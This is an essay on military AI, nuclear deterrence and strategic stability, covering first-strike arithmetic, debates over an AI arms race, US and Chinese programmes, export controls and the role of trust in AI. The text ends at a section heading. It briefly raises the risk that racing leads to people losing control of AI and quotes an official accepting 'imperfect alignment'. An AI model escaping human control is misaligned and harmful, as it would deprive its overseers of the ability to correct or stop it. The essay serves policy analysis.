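# Military AI, deterrence and strategic stability, and the case for positive-sum commitments between states

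## What deterrence, strategic stability and arms races mean

Military AI consists of machine-learning systems that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, command, cyber operations, logistics or weapons. Much of the concern about it involves nuclear weapons. A system that found hidden missiles, or that hurried a president's decision in a crisis, could change the odds of a nuclear war without firing anything. Strategists hold four main views of what states should do. Some want their own state to gain and keep superiority in military AI. Others expect nuclear deterrence to keep preventing major war despite advances in AI. A third, more recent view is that states should threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A fourth is that rivals should bind one another through commitments that make them all safer. All four camps use concepts that strategists developed for bombers and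 missiles early in the Cold War.

### The nuclear setting

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Russia, the United States and China matter most here. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that in January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads available for use and China about 620. Their figures imply about 3,700 for the United States (5,042 in total, less 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantling). Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on ballistic missiles at high alert. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles.

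China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. Even if it passed 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of the present Russian or American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The two governments used to declare their deployed forces under the treaty, but outsiders now have to estimate how large those forces are.

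### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack or other action by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to do terrible damage after an attack, whether or not the attack succeeds, for example with submarine-launched missiles that can reach the attacker's cities. In deterrence by denial, the defender reduces the expected gain by making the attack likely to fail, for example with a missile shield.

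Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat of punishment, since a defence that stops nine warheads in ten still lets the tenth destroy a city. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, concluded in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars but must from then on be to avert them. An essay on AI and deterrence from the Modern War Institute at West Point treats his remark as the start of a body of theory still unmatched for thinking about mutual vulnerability.

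An attacker can try to avoid retaliation by destroying its opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them, which strategists call a counterforce strike. States counter this threat with second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A state's deterrent therefore depends more on how many of its weapons would survive an attack than on how many it owns.

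Submarines are the usual way to ensure that some nuclear weapons survive a first strike. According to Kristensen and Korda, the states that first put nuclear missiles to sea argued that submarines stabilize the balance because a surprise attack can hardly reach them. The same missiles can also destabilize it, because they arrive much sooner when fired from close to an enemy's coast than from another continent, which makes them useful for a first strike as well as a second.

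### Stability and the security dilemma

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first in a crisis or to build arms to keep its deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that war can still break out between stable rivals, but only if one of them chooses it to protect a core interest, never because it feels forced to strike first.

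Strategic stability combines crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, with arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to build more weapons in quieter times. One can exist without the other. For example, a state might respond to a rival's new missile shield by doubling its missiles. This preserves its second strike, so neither side gains a reason to shoot first in a crisis. But the rival may then enlarge the shield, which would continue the arms race.

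Most arms building stems from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. This can happen even when no state is aggressive. China is developing an early-warning system and may have begun to place a few warheads with its operational forces, which Kristensen and Korda read as an effort to strengthen its second strike. In the United States, advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's new deployments as a reason to load more warheads onto existing launchers and to reactivate empty ones. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, sees a self-reinforcing cycle in which the great powers protect their security in ways that deepen everyone's insecurity. However, Kristensen and Korda infer China's motives from what it deploys, and the American advocates do not speak for their government, so these examples suggest a security dilemma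 but do not prove one.

Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second strike to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces than states that doubt it. A state in doubt might, for instance, let machines act faster than people can follow. He presents this as a theoretical expectation. Militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into the nuclear domain, and he says the evidence to test it does not exist yet.

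### The fear of surprise attack, in numbers

A state that does not want war may still start one because it fears that its rival is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic treatment of this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on nuclear strategy. He asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a book first published in 1960, begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

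A little arithmetic shows what the danger depends on. Count the cost of no war as 0. Let F be what a state loses in a war that it starts by striking first, including whatever retaliation it then suffers. Let S be what it loses if the rival strikes first, and p its estimate of the chance that the rival will. Striking costs F. Waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, which comes to pS on average. A state that looks only at expected cost will strike when pS is greater than F, that is, when

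p > F/S

With F = 90 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.9. The state must be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming before it prefers to strike first, because retaliation would be so heavy that striking first saves it little. Suppose a new technology lets the state destroy most of its rival's missiles before they are launched, so that F falls to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. A state that thinks an attack is 50 per cent likely would have waited before but would now strike first, even though neither side has become more hostile.

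Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". His formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) has an extra term for the value of no war and reduces to F/S when that value is 0. He used the formula to judge weapons. Vulnerable forces on one side lower the other side's critical risk, and submarines or hardened missiles raise it.

His example was a plan to strengthen deterrence by putting unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to retaliation and the Soviet F would hardly change. But they would do great damage if the United States fired first, so the Soviet S would rise steeply. If S went from 100 to 150 while F stayed at 90 (the numbers are only illustrative), the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The missiles would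 also make an American first strike more attractive, so Soviet planners would raise their estimate of p, which would weaken deterrence further.

By similar reasoning, Schelling pointed out that limiting missile numbers can weaken deterrence, contrary to ordinary views of disarmament. If both sides have the same number of missiles, and each missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying one of the enemy's, a first strike leaves the victim with about a fifth of its missiles. That is about 200 if each side started with 1,000, but only about 20 if each started with 100, which may be too few to deter an attack.

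The simple version leaves out four things. First, it sets the loss from no war at 0, but peace can also go very badly. Ellsberg had in mind defeat in a limited war, lost allies, or an uprising at home. If continued peace brings a loss of N, the threshold becomes (F − N)/(S − N). With F = 40 and S = 100, the threshold is 0.25 when N = 20 and zero when N = 40, at which point any suspicion of an attack would be enough to justify striking first. Second, the simple version treats the decision as a single moment, but small risks add up in a long crisis. A rival with a 5 per cent chance of attacking at each of ten turns presents a total risk of about 40 per cent. Third, it includes only two players, and no third party with a motive to set them against each other. Fourth, it assumes that somebody calculates, whereas Ellsberg allowed for impulsive leaders, poor coordination and subordinates who act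 without orders.

The most important omission is that p is not fixed. It depends on what the rival fears, which depends in turn on what the rival thinks the first state fears. Schelling tried to show that such fears feed on each other until one side attacks, but found that between two calculating players they do not. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and falling victim to surprise at −0.5. Each also has some known chance of attacking through irrationality or mistake. So long as that chance is below 0.5 for both, both hold back, and worrying about the other's worry does not raise the risk of attack. If it goes even slightly above 0.5 for either, both are certain to attack at once.

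The spiral comes back when the players rely on imperfect warning. An operator can mistake an incoming bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, a system that misses fewer attacks will raise more false alarms. A state that grows more afraid requires less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has good reason to require less evidence too. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they leave both sides worse off than if they had agreed on less sensitive systems.

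Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can look at a radar but cannot see how long the officers using it will wait to be sure that an alarm is real. He thought a rich state might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system. Even that is not always safe, since he found that some technical improvements could lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

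None of these quantities can be measured in a real crisis, and the models do not predict anything. Ellsberg called his own model at most "a machine for asking useful questions". For military AI, useful questions include whether it lowers F by exposing the rival's forces, whether it raises p by making the rival harder to read, and whether it changes how much evidence leaders wait for.

### How a conflict grows

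Escalation is an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict. Deliberate escalation happens when a state chooses to widen a war and understands how the other side will react. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but misjudges how the other side will interpret the act. Accidental escalation starts with an event that the state's leaders did not intend, such as a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised launch.

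The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came close to inadvertent escalation. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear roles. A Pakistani commander could have mistaken the strikes for the start of an attempt to disarm the country. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, and the conflict ended without it.

The best-known near-accident happened in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system had no machine learning, so Horowitz tells the story as a warning about computers in nuclear command in general.

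These categories blur in practice because states use the risk of losing control as a threat. Schelling compared this to two people in a boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip us both into the water", the other won't believe him. If he starts to rock the boat, the threat becomes credible, because he may tip it over without meaning to. Schelling called this brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. He argued that a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe for every week of defiance puts pressure on an opponent much as a steady weekly loss would. A government that sends troops or aircraft into a confrontation may be doing this even if it wouldn't describe it that way, and faster machines would change how quickly the risk of war rises.

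### What armed forces use AI for

It helps to separate three kinds of AI in war that people often treat as one: aids to human decisions, weapons that act on their own, and general-purpose models that companies build mostly for civilian customers.

A decision aid produces something for a person to act on, such as a warning, a plan or a list of possible targets. In intelligence and targeting, SIPRI reports that the reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine in 2025 led policymakers to pay particular attention to decision support systems. In command, General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would improve situational awareness and speed up human decisions. Nuclear command and control systems are very secret, but Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's main role in them is still logistical support, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance,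 and not targeting or launch decisions.

Such aids leave the choice to a person but can change the conditions under which that person decides. SIPRI (2025) warned that pressure from automated capabilities to react faster may make decision makers more likely to miscalculate, including in decisions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

States also use AI to deceive in cyber and information operations. Russia has often used deepfakes, fabricated audio or video of real people, in its war against Ukraine. A convincing fake of someone in a nuclear chain of command would be much more serious, and the Modern War Institute essay lists it among the things more advanced AI could make possible.

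An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued for more than ten years about the exact definition, which will determine whose weapons a future agreement covers. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, partly to exclude ordinary guided missiles. Most other states reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate identification requirement would make the definition too narrow.

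Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia says it tested in October 2025, is hard to classify. The Modern War Institute essay treats it as a fully autonomous nuclear system. But if a crew sends it to a fixed target, it steers itself but doesn't select the target, so on a strict reading it falls outside the definition. The definition also doesn't require machine learning.

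General-purpose frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day, trained for a wide range of tasks, and include the models behind popular chatbots. They are not weapons, and Bruun and colleagues treat the security risks of civilian AI separately from military AI, as diplomats largely do. Whether a model counts as military AI depends on how it is used. If an army uses one to summarise intelligence reports, it becomes a decision aid, but an inspector could not tell this by examining the model alone.

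### Whether there is an "AI arms race"

In an arms race, rival states build up their forces in response to each other. Politicians and journalists often call the competition between the United States and China over AI an arms race, but many scholars object to the term. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they tend to reject the term for AI as a whole. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy, while an arms race is about weapons. Writers who accept this prefer "technology race", or compare AI with the space race, in which states competed in large part for prestige.

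A state values missiles mostly for what they can do to a rival or stop a rival from doing. Software that designs medicines or runs factories is valuable to its owner even if no rival exists, and a rival's version may do the owner no harm. A government that treats both as armaments will mistake some of a rival's gains for its own losses, and may restrict technology that would have benefited everyone.

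General-purpose technologies also spread slowly. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb such a technology often mattered more than being the first to invent it. A state that leads in research may therefore gain little military advantage for some time, so the usual picture of a race with a finishing line and one winner fits this kind of competition badly.

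However, Hatz notes that the same scholars accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications. The civilian and military parts of the race are also hard to separate, because both use the same chips and often the same models, and a cautious defence ministry may count a rival's civilian progress as military potential.

That is more likely when states cannot see each other's progress. The United States and Britain detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters carried by aircraft. Nothing comparable would reveal that a rival had trained a much more capable model, and the surprise in the United States at the cheap and capable systems of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests how wrong estimates of a rival's progress can be. States that don't know how far ahead or behind they are may build for the worst case, which is how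 a security dilemma works. "Arms race" is a fair description of competition in targeting systems, autonomous weapons and offensive cyber tools, where one state's gain can directly threaten another's forces. Calling competition in AI as a whole an arms race assumes a conflict of interest that nobody has shown to exist for most uses of the technology.

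## The case for seeking military superiority in AI

The US government uses the word "race", whatever scholars think of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", as The Straits Times reported in *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He suggested that even the large US defence budget would not protect the country if China pulled away. Bessent manages US relations with China on AI, and in his public remarks over the year he set out fairly completely the view that a state should get ahead in AI and stay there.

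### The argument

The case for seeking military superiority in AI starts from the belief that the rival will not hold back. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said in remarks that NDTV Profit carried in *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. If he is right, a state that holds back loses ground and gets nothing in return.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes this view but sets out its logic as a game. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. A state scores 4 if it races to AGI alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the rival races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing brings a state 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so both sides race. They end up with 2 each when they could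 have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Advocates of racing think a state that holds back alone would fare very badly, because they expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Many people who want military superiority don't believe this. A general, for example, can want better drones and faster planning than the enemy has without holding any opinion about AGI.

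In the military version, a lead deters mainly by denial. Ukraine is the usual example. It had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia and turned to cheap drones, which by one estimate account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). But Ukraine was the weaker side, so the example is better support for having such weapons than for being ahead overall.

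Superiority could also mean a stronger counterforce capability, which by Ellsberg's reasoning makes a first strike more tempting to the leading state and more frightening to its rival. Bessent does not distinguish between these two kinds of lead, and a rival may not be able to either.

A lead is also meant to give a state time to be cautious. A state two years ahead could spend a year on testing and still be ahead, while a state one month ahead could not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a related argument, that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. If that is true, whoever reaches a new level of capability first can study it before anyone else has it. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident in their ability to launch a second strike, but a state can have that confidence while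 behind in AI, so his point does not support seeking a lead.

Finally, advocates say that states negotiate good agreements from a position of strength. Bessent did not think the US and China would be holding talks on AI if China were leading, and he wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

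### The version that wants a lead and a slower pace

Some heads of AI companies share the goal but do not want to rush toward it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments.

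These positions are consistent if the leader uses its lead to slow down. Keeping chips from its rival preserves the gap, which lets the leader go more slowly than it otherwise could. But going slowly narrows the gap. Once the gap has closed, the leader must speed up again or persuade the rival to slow down too, and it is no longer negotiating from strength. So Amodei's position needs either very effective chip controls or an agreement with China fairly early on.

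President Trump has emphasized winning, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). When he and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

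### American programmes

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the view into orders on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. Among other things, the projects are to

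- find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against enemies that have it
- build AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target
- turn intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years"
- give commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff.

Another project, Grant, is meant to change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". Hegseth did not explain what that would involve. If it means continually adjusting pressure on a rival and watching the response, the rival would have more actions to misread.

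Hegseth also changed the rules for buying and approving AI. The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a company's AI.

Official documents give less detail about funding. The January memorandum promises "substantial" investment in computing but gives no total. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but that category covers drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so it overlaps only partly with military AI.

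On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last created one in 2019, for space. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the new command is about a year away. It is to have "service-like authorities", so that the people who buy drones and the people who fight with them work in one organisation. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each of the armed services will also set up a component command. In the same speech Hegseth asked Congress for $350 billion, which Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* describes as new defence spending in general, so the figure is not the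 cost of the command or of military AI.

### Export controls

A state can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Since 2022 the United States has done the latter mainly by restricting exports of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Bessent told a House committee that the US has a substantial lead in these chips and that keeping them from other countries is very important, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

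The policy moved in both directions during 2026. In January the Commerce Department loosened it through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which ended the presumption of refusal for licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips. Officials now judge each of these applications on its merits. A seller must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, and it may ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. Applications to sell China better chips still face a presumption of refusal.

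The administration tightened the controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, this time covering computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That is the output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and a tiny fraction of what companies use to train a leading model. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,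 Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exemption for users headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The tightening came after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, and on the day Trump set off to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often takes such steps before these meetings, which makes the rule's purpose unclear. It may be meant to hold China back for the long term, to be traded away in negotiations, or to answer criticism at home, and China will plan according to which of these it believes.

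### What China is doing

Chinese strategists expect warfare to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will be built into command, intelligence and weapons, as computer networks already are. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for faster and more integrated development of mechanised, networked and intelligentized forces. This wording shows that the party treats AI as one part of an ongoing modernisation.

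Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many newer private firms also won contracts. Such notices leave out secret work and record what the military wanted to buy, which may differ from what it can use. China's published defence budget has no line for AI, so any comparison with American spending is a guess.

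These records support the claim that China will not hold back in military AI. They do not show that it is racing to AGI, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Victor Gao, who is vice-president of a Chinese think tank but not an official, has said that his country "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He is describing a wish not to be dominated, and an American hawk could say the same about the United States.

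### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that a lead in AI lasts long enough to be worth much, because rivals can steal models or learn from them. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models to improve their own. This technique, called distillation, narrows a gap without repeating the original research. Bessent calls it stealing. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* reports that in May he had described China as "trailing substantially".

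Advocates reply that a lead in hardware should last longer than a lead in models, because chips cannot be copied through distillation. They also argue that a short lead may be enough. If AI systems begin to do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage. This second argument is hard to reconcile with the promise of caution, because a pause would set the leader back most when its systems were changing fastest and it understood them least.

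A rival that expects to lose may also strike first. In Ellsberg's formula, a state strikes first when it puts the probability of being attacked above a threshold, and that threshold falls as the loss it expects from peace rises. Suppose a state would lose 90 by striking first, 100 by being struck, and nothing in peace. Its threshold is 90 per cent. If it instead expects peace to end in domination by a rival with far better AI, and counts that as a loss of 80, the threshold falls to (90 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 50 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race.

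The best reply is that no lead would be that decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. A rival that believed him could wait calmly. But if he is right, the leader would gain much less, and Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter would be false. Advocates cannot easily claim both that a lead is worth racing for and that rivals would accept it, because the advantage that justifies the race also gives rivals a reason to stop the leader.

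The third objection is that racing itself makes AI more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom on safety that ends with people losing control of AI altogether, which would be a disaster for the winner too. They are concerned with AGI, but Hegseth stated the trade-off plainly for military AI in the January memorandum, where he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

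Adding this danger to the game changes the answer. Suppose each state that races creates a risk worth 1.5 to both sides, since a loss of control would not stop at a border. (The figure is only illustrative.)

| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the shared risk | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

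The state's best choice now depends on what its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state does better by holding back too (3 against 2.5). If the rival races, the state still does slightly better by racing (−1 against −1.5). With these payoffs, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. If the risk were below 1 per racer, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

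Much then depends on what each side believes about the other, and each can influence the other's beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty implausible and argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. An advocate can answer that a state that wrongly assumes its opponent won't race gets the worst outcome, and that China's intentions are much harder to check than contracts. That answer is reasonable for drones and targeting, where the contracts exist, but weaker for AGI, where the evidence that China is racing is thin.

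### What would show that a lead buys safety

If a lead in AI allows more caution, governments and companies should become more careful as they pull ahead. That does not appear to have happened in 2026. The administration believed that it was well ahead, but Trump still cited the wish to stay ahead as his reason for avoiding new guardrails. A lead gives no extra time for caution if the country holding it is unwilling to let it narrow. The argument would have better support if testing periods for military systems lengthened and shortened with American estimates of the gap.

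The claim about bargaining is harder to judge. The talks of November 2026, which produced an understanding on human control, took place while the United States was ahead, as Bessent would predict. But a state that is behind also has an obvious motive to slow the leader down, so China might have negotiated anyway. The evidence from older cases is mixed. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons when it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, four years after NATO began to deploy its own in Europe. The Western missiles matched a Soviet force already in place, so the case supports bargaining from parity at least as well as bargaining from superiority.

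## The case that nuclear deterrence will hold

A state that can always retaliate with nuclear weapons limits what a rival can force it to do, however good the rival's AI becomes. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They give the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's and whose conventional forces are far weaker. The United States still has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russian leaders would risk a nuclear war for. Disputes between nuclear powers, they argue, depend less on which side is stronger than on which will take more risk. AI could make a state much stronger without making its cities any safer from retaliation.

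If they are right, the loser of an AI race would be poorer and weaker than the winner, but not at its mercy.

An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, by cutting the rival's leaders off from their forces, or by shooting down the missiles that survive. Any of these would have to work almost perfectly. Winter-Levy points out that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single submarine could still face devastating retaliation.

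Suppose an attacker has to destroy 20 hidden launchers and has a 95 per cent chance with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Even at 99 per cent per launcher, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. Real attempts would not be independent, since a stolen patrol schedule could expose every launcher together and one effective countermeasure could save most of them. But the attacker cannot rehearse the whole strike to find out which would happen. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system's list of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

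### How trust in AI changes over time

In a 2026 article, Horowitz tries to explain why experts disagree so much about AI and nuclear risk. Some expect AI to detect missile launches sooner and give leaders more time to think, but more expect it to cause errors and haste. Horowitz thinks both groups could be right at different times, because the risk depends on the gap between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works.

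Early on, users fall into automation bias, trusting a machine more than its record justifies. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz gives the example of software that is right 80 per cent of the time but whose users treat it as 95 per cent accurate. It would make four times as many errors as they expect. He considers this early period the most dangerous for strategic stability. A watch officer may believe a false alarm, and leaders who overrate their AI surveillance may take risks in a crisis.

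Accidents and disappointments then lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, until people trust it less than they should. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept their soldiers using muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, and the delay probably hurt their army. The nuclear equivalent would be a military refusing a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI, properly used, could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient. A state that trusted AI too little would forgo both benefits.

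With enough experience, people's expectations of a system come to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. Training can speed this up. He also allows that a slight trust gap may be useful in early warning, because a sceptical officer is more likely to question an alarm.

Horowitz describes the curve as notional, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never followed it. It is also hard to use as a guide to policy, because a government can tell whether its officers trust a system too much only if it knows how accurate the system is. But software that detects nuclear attacks can be tested only on simulated ones.

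### Why a secure second strike encourages caution

Horowitz's other main factor is how sure a state is that it could retaliate. As AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear that an enemy will kill them or destroy their forces before they can give an order. A state with a secure second strike can wait before responding. For that state, Horowitz told Texas National Security Review, "it doesn't matter how fast somebody is coming at you". Using faster machines in its nuclear command would bring little benefit, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

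A state that doubts its second-strike capability may think it will lose any chance to retaliate if it waits. It may adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Or it may adopt pre-delegation, authorizing commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with their leaders, which is roughly what the Soviet Perimeter system was for. AI could make both policies look more practical than they are.

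Horowitz uses this reasoning to suggest that confidence in the American second strike is one reason senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of the nuclear system. He worries most about North Korea, and names Pakistan as another state that may feel vulnerable enough to find automation tempting. He offers no evidence of what either country is building, and admits he has "no idea what North Korea actually thinks".

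Russia fits the theory less well. With its large arsenal, it should be as confident as the United States that it could retaliate, yet it has worked on the Poseidon drone, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia seeing its conventional forces as inferior, so that it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about retaliation. If either cause can explain why a state automates, the theory becomes harder to disprove.

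Horowitz does not say how confident China is in its second strike, so applying his argument to China is inference. China's smaller arsenal and separately stored warheads should make automation more tempting to it than to the United States, though less so as the arsenal grows. Horowitz notes that larger arsenals might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI, which is an awkward implication for arms control. But Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects insecure states to resist such pledges, so the agreement is modest evidence that China's leaders are not very worried about their second strike.

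One can also extend his remark about Pakistan to a repeat of the May 2025 fighting with India. Faster strikes would give Pakistani commanders less time to judge whether an attempt to disarm them had begun, and so more reason to decide in advance how to respond. But automation could also reassure a state in this position. Horowitz notes that uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months may be harder to destroy than ones that return often to base. A state that used them would have less reason to fear a first strike, though it would have more reason to worry about accidents.

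Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz thinks they may welcome software that cannot refuse an order to fire. He adds that Leninist states such as China may be especially likely to do so, because they tend not to divide military power among competing forces. But autocrats also dislike giving up control, to machines or anyone else, so he expects some to hesitate at first.

### Why armed forces may go slowly

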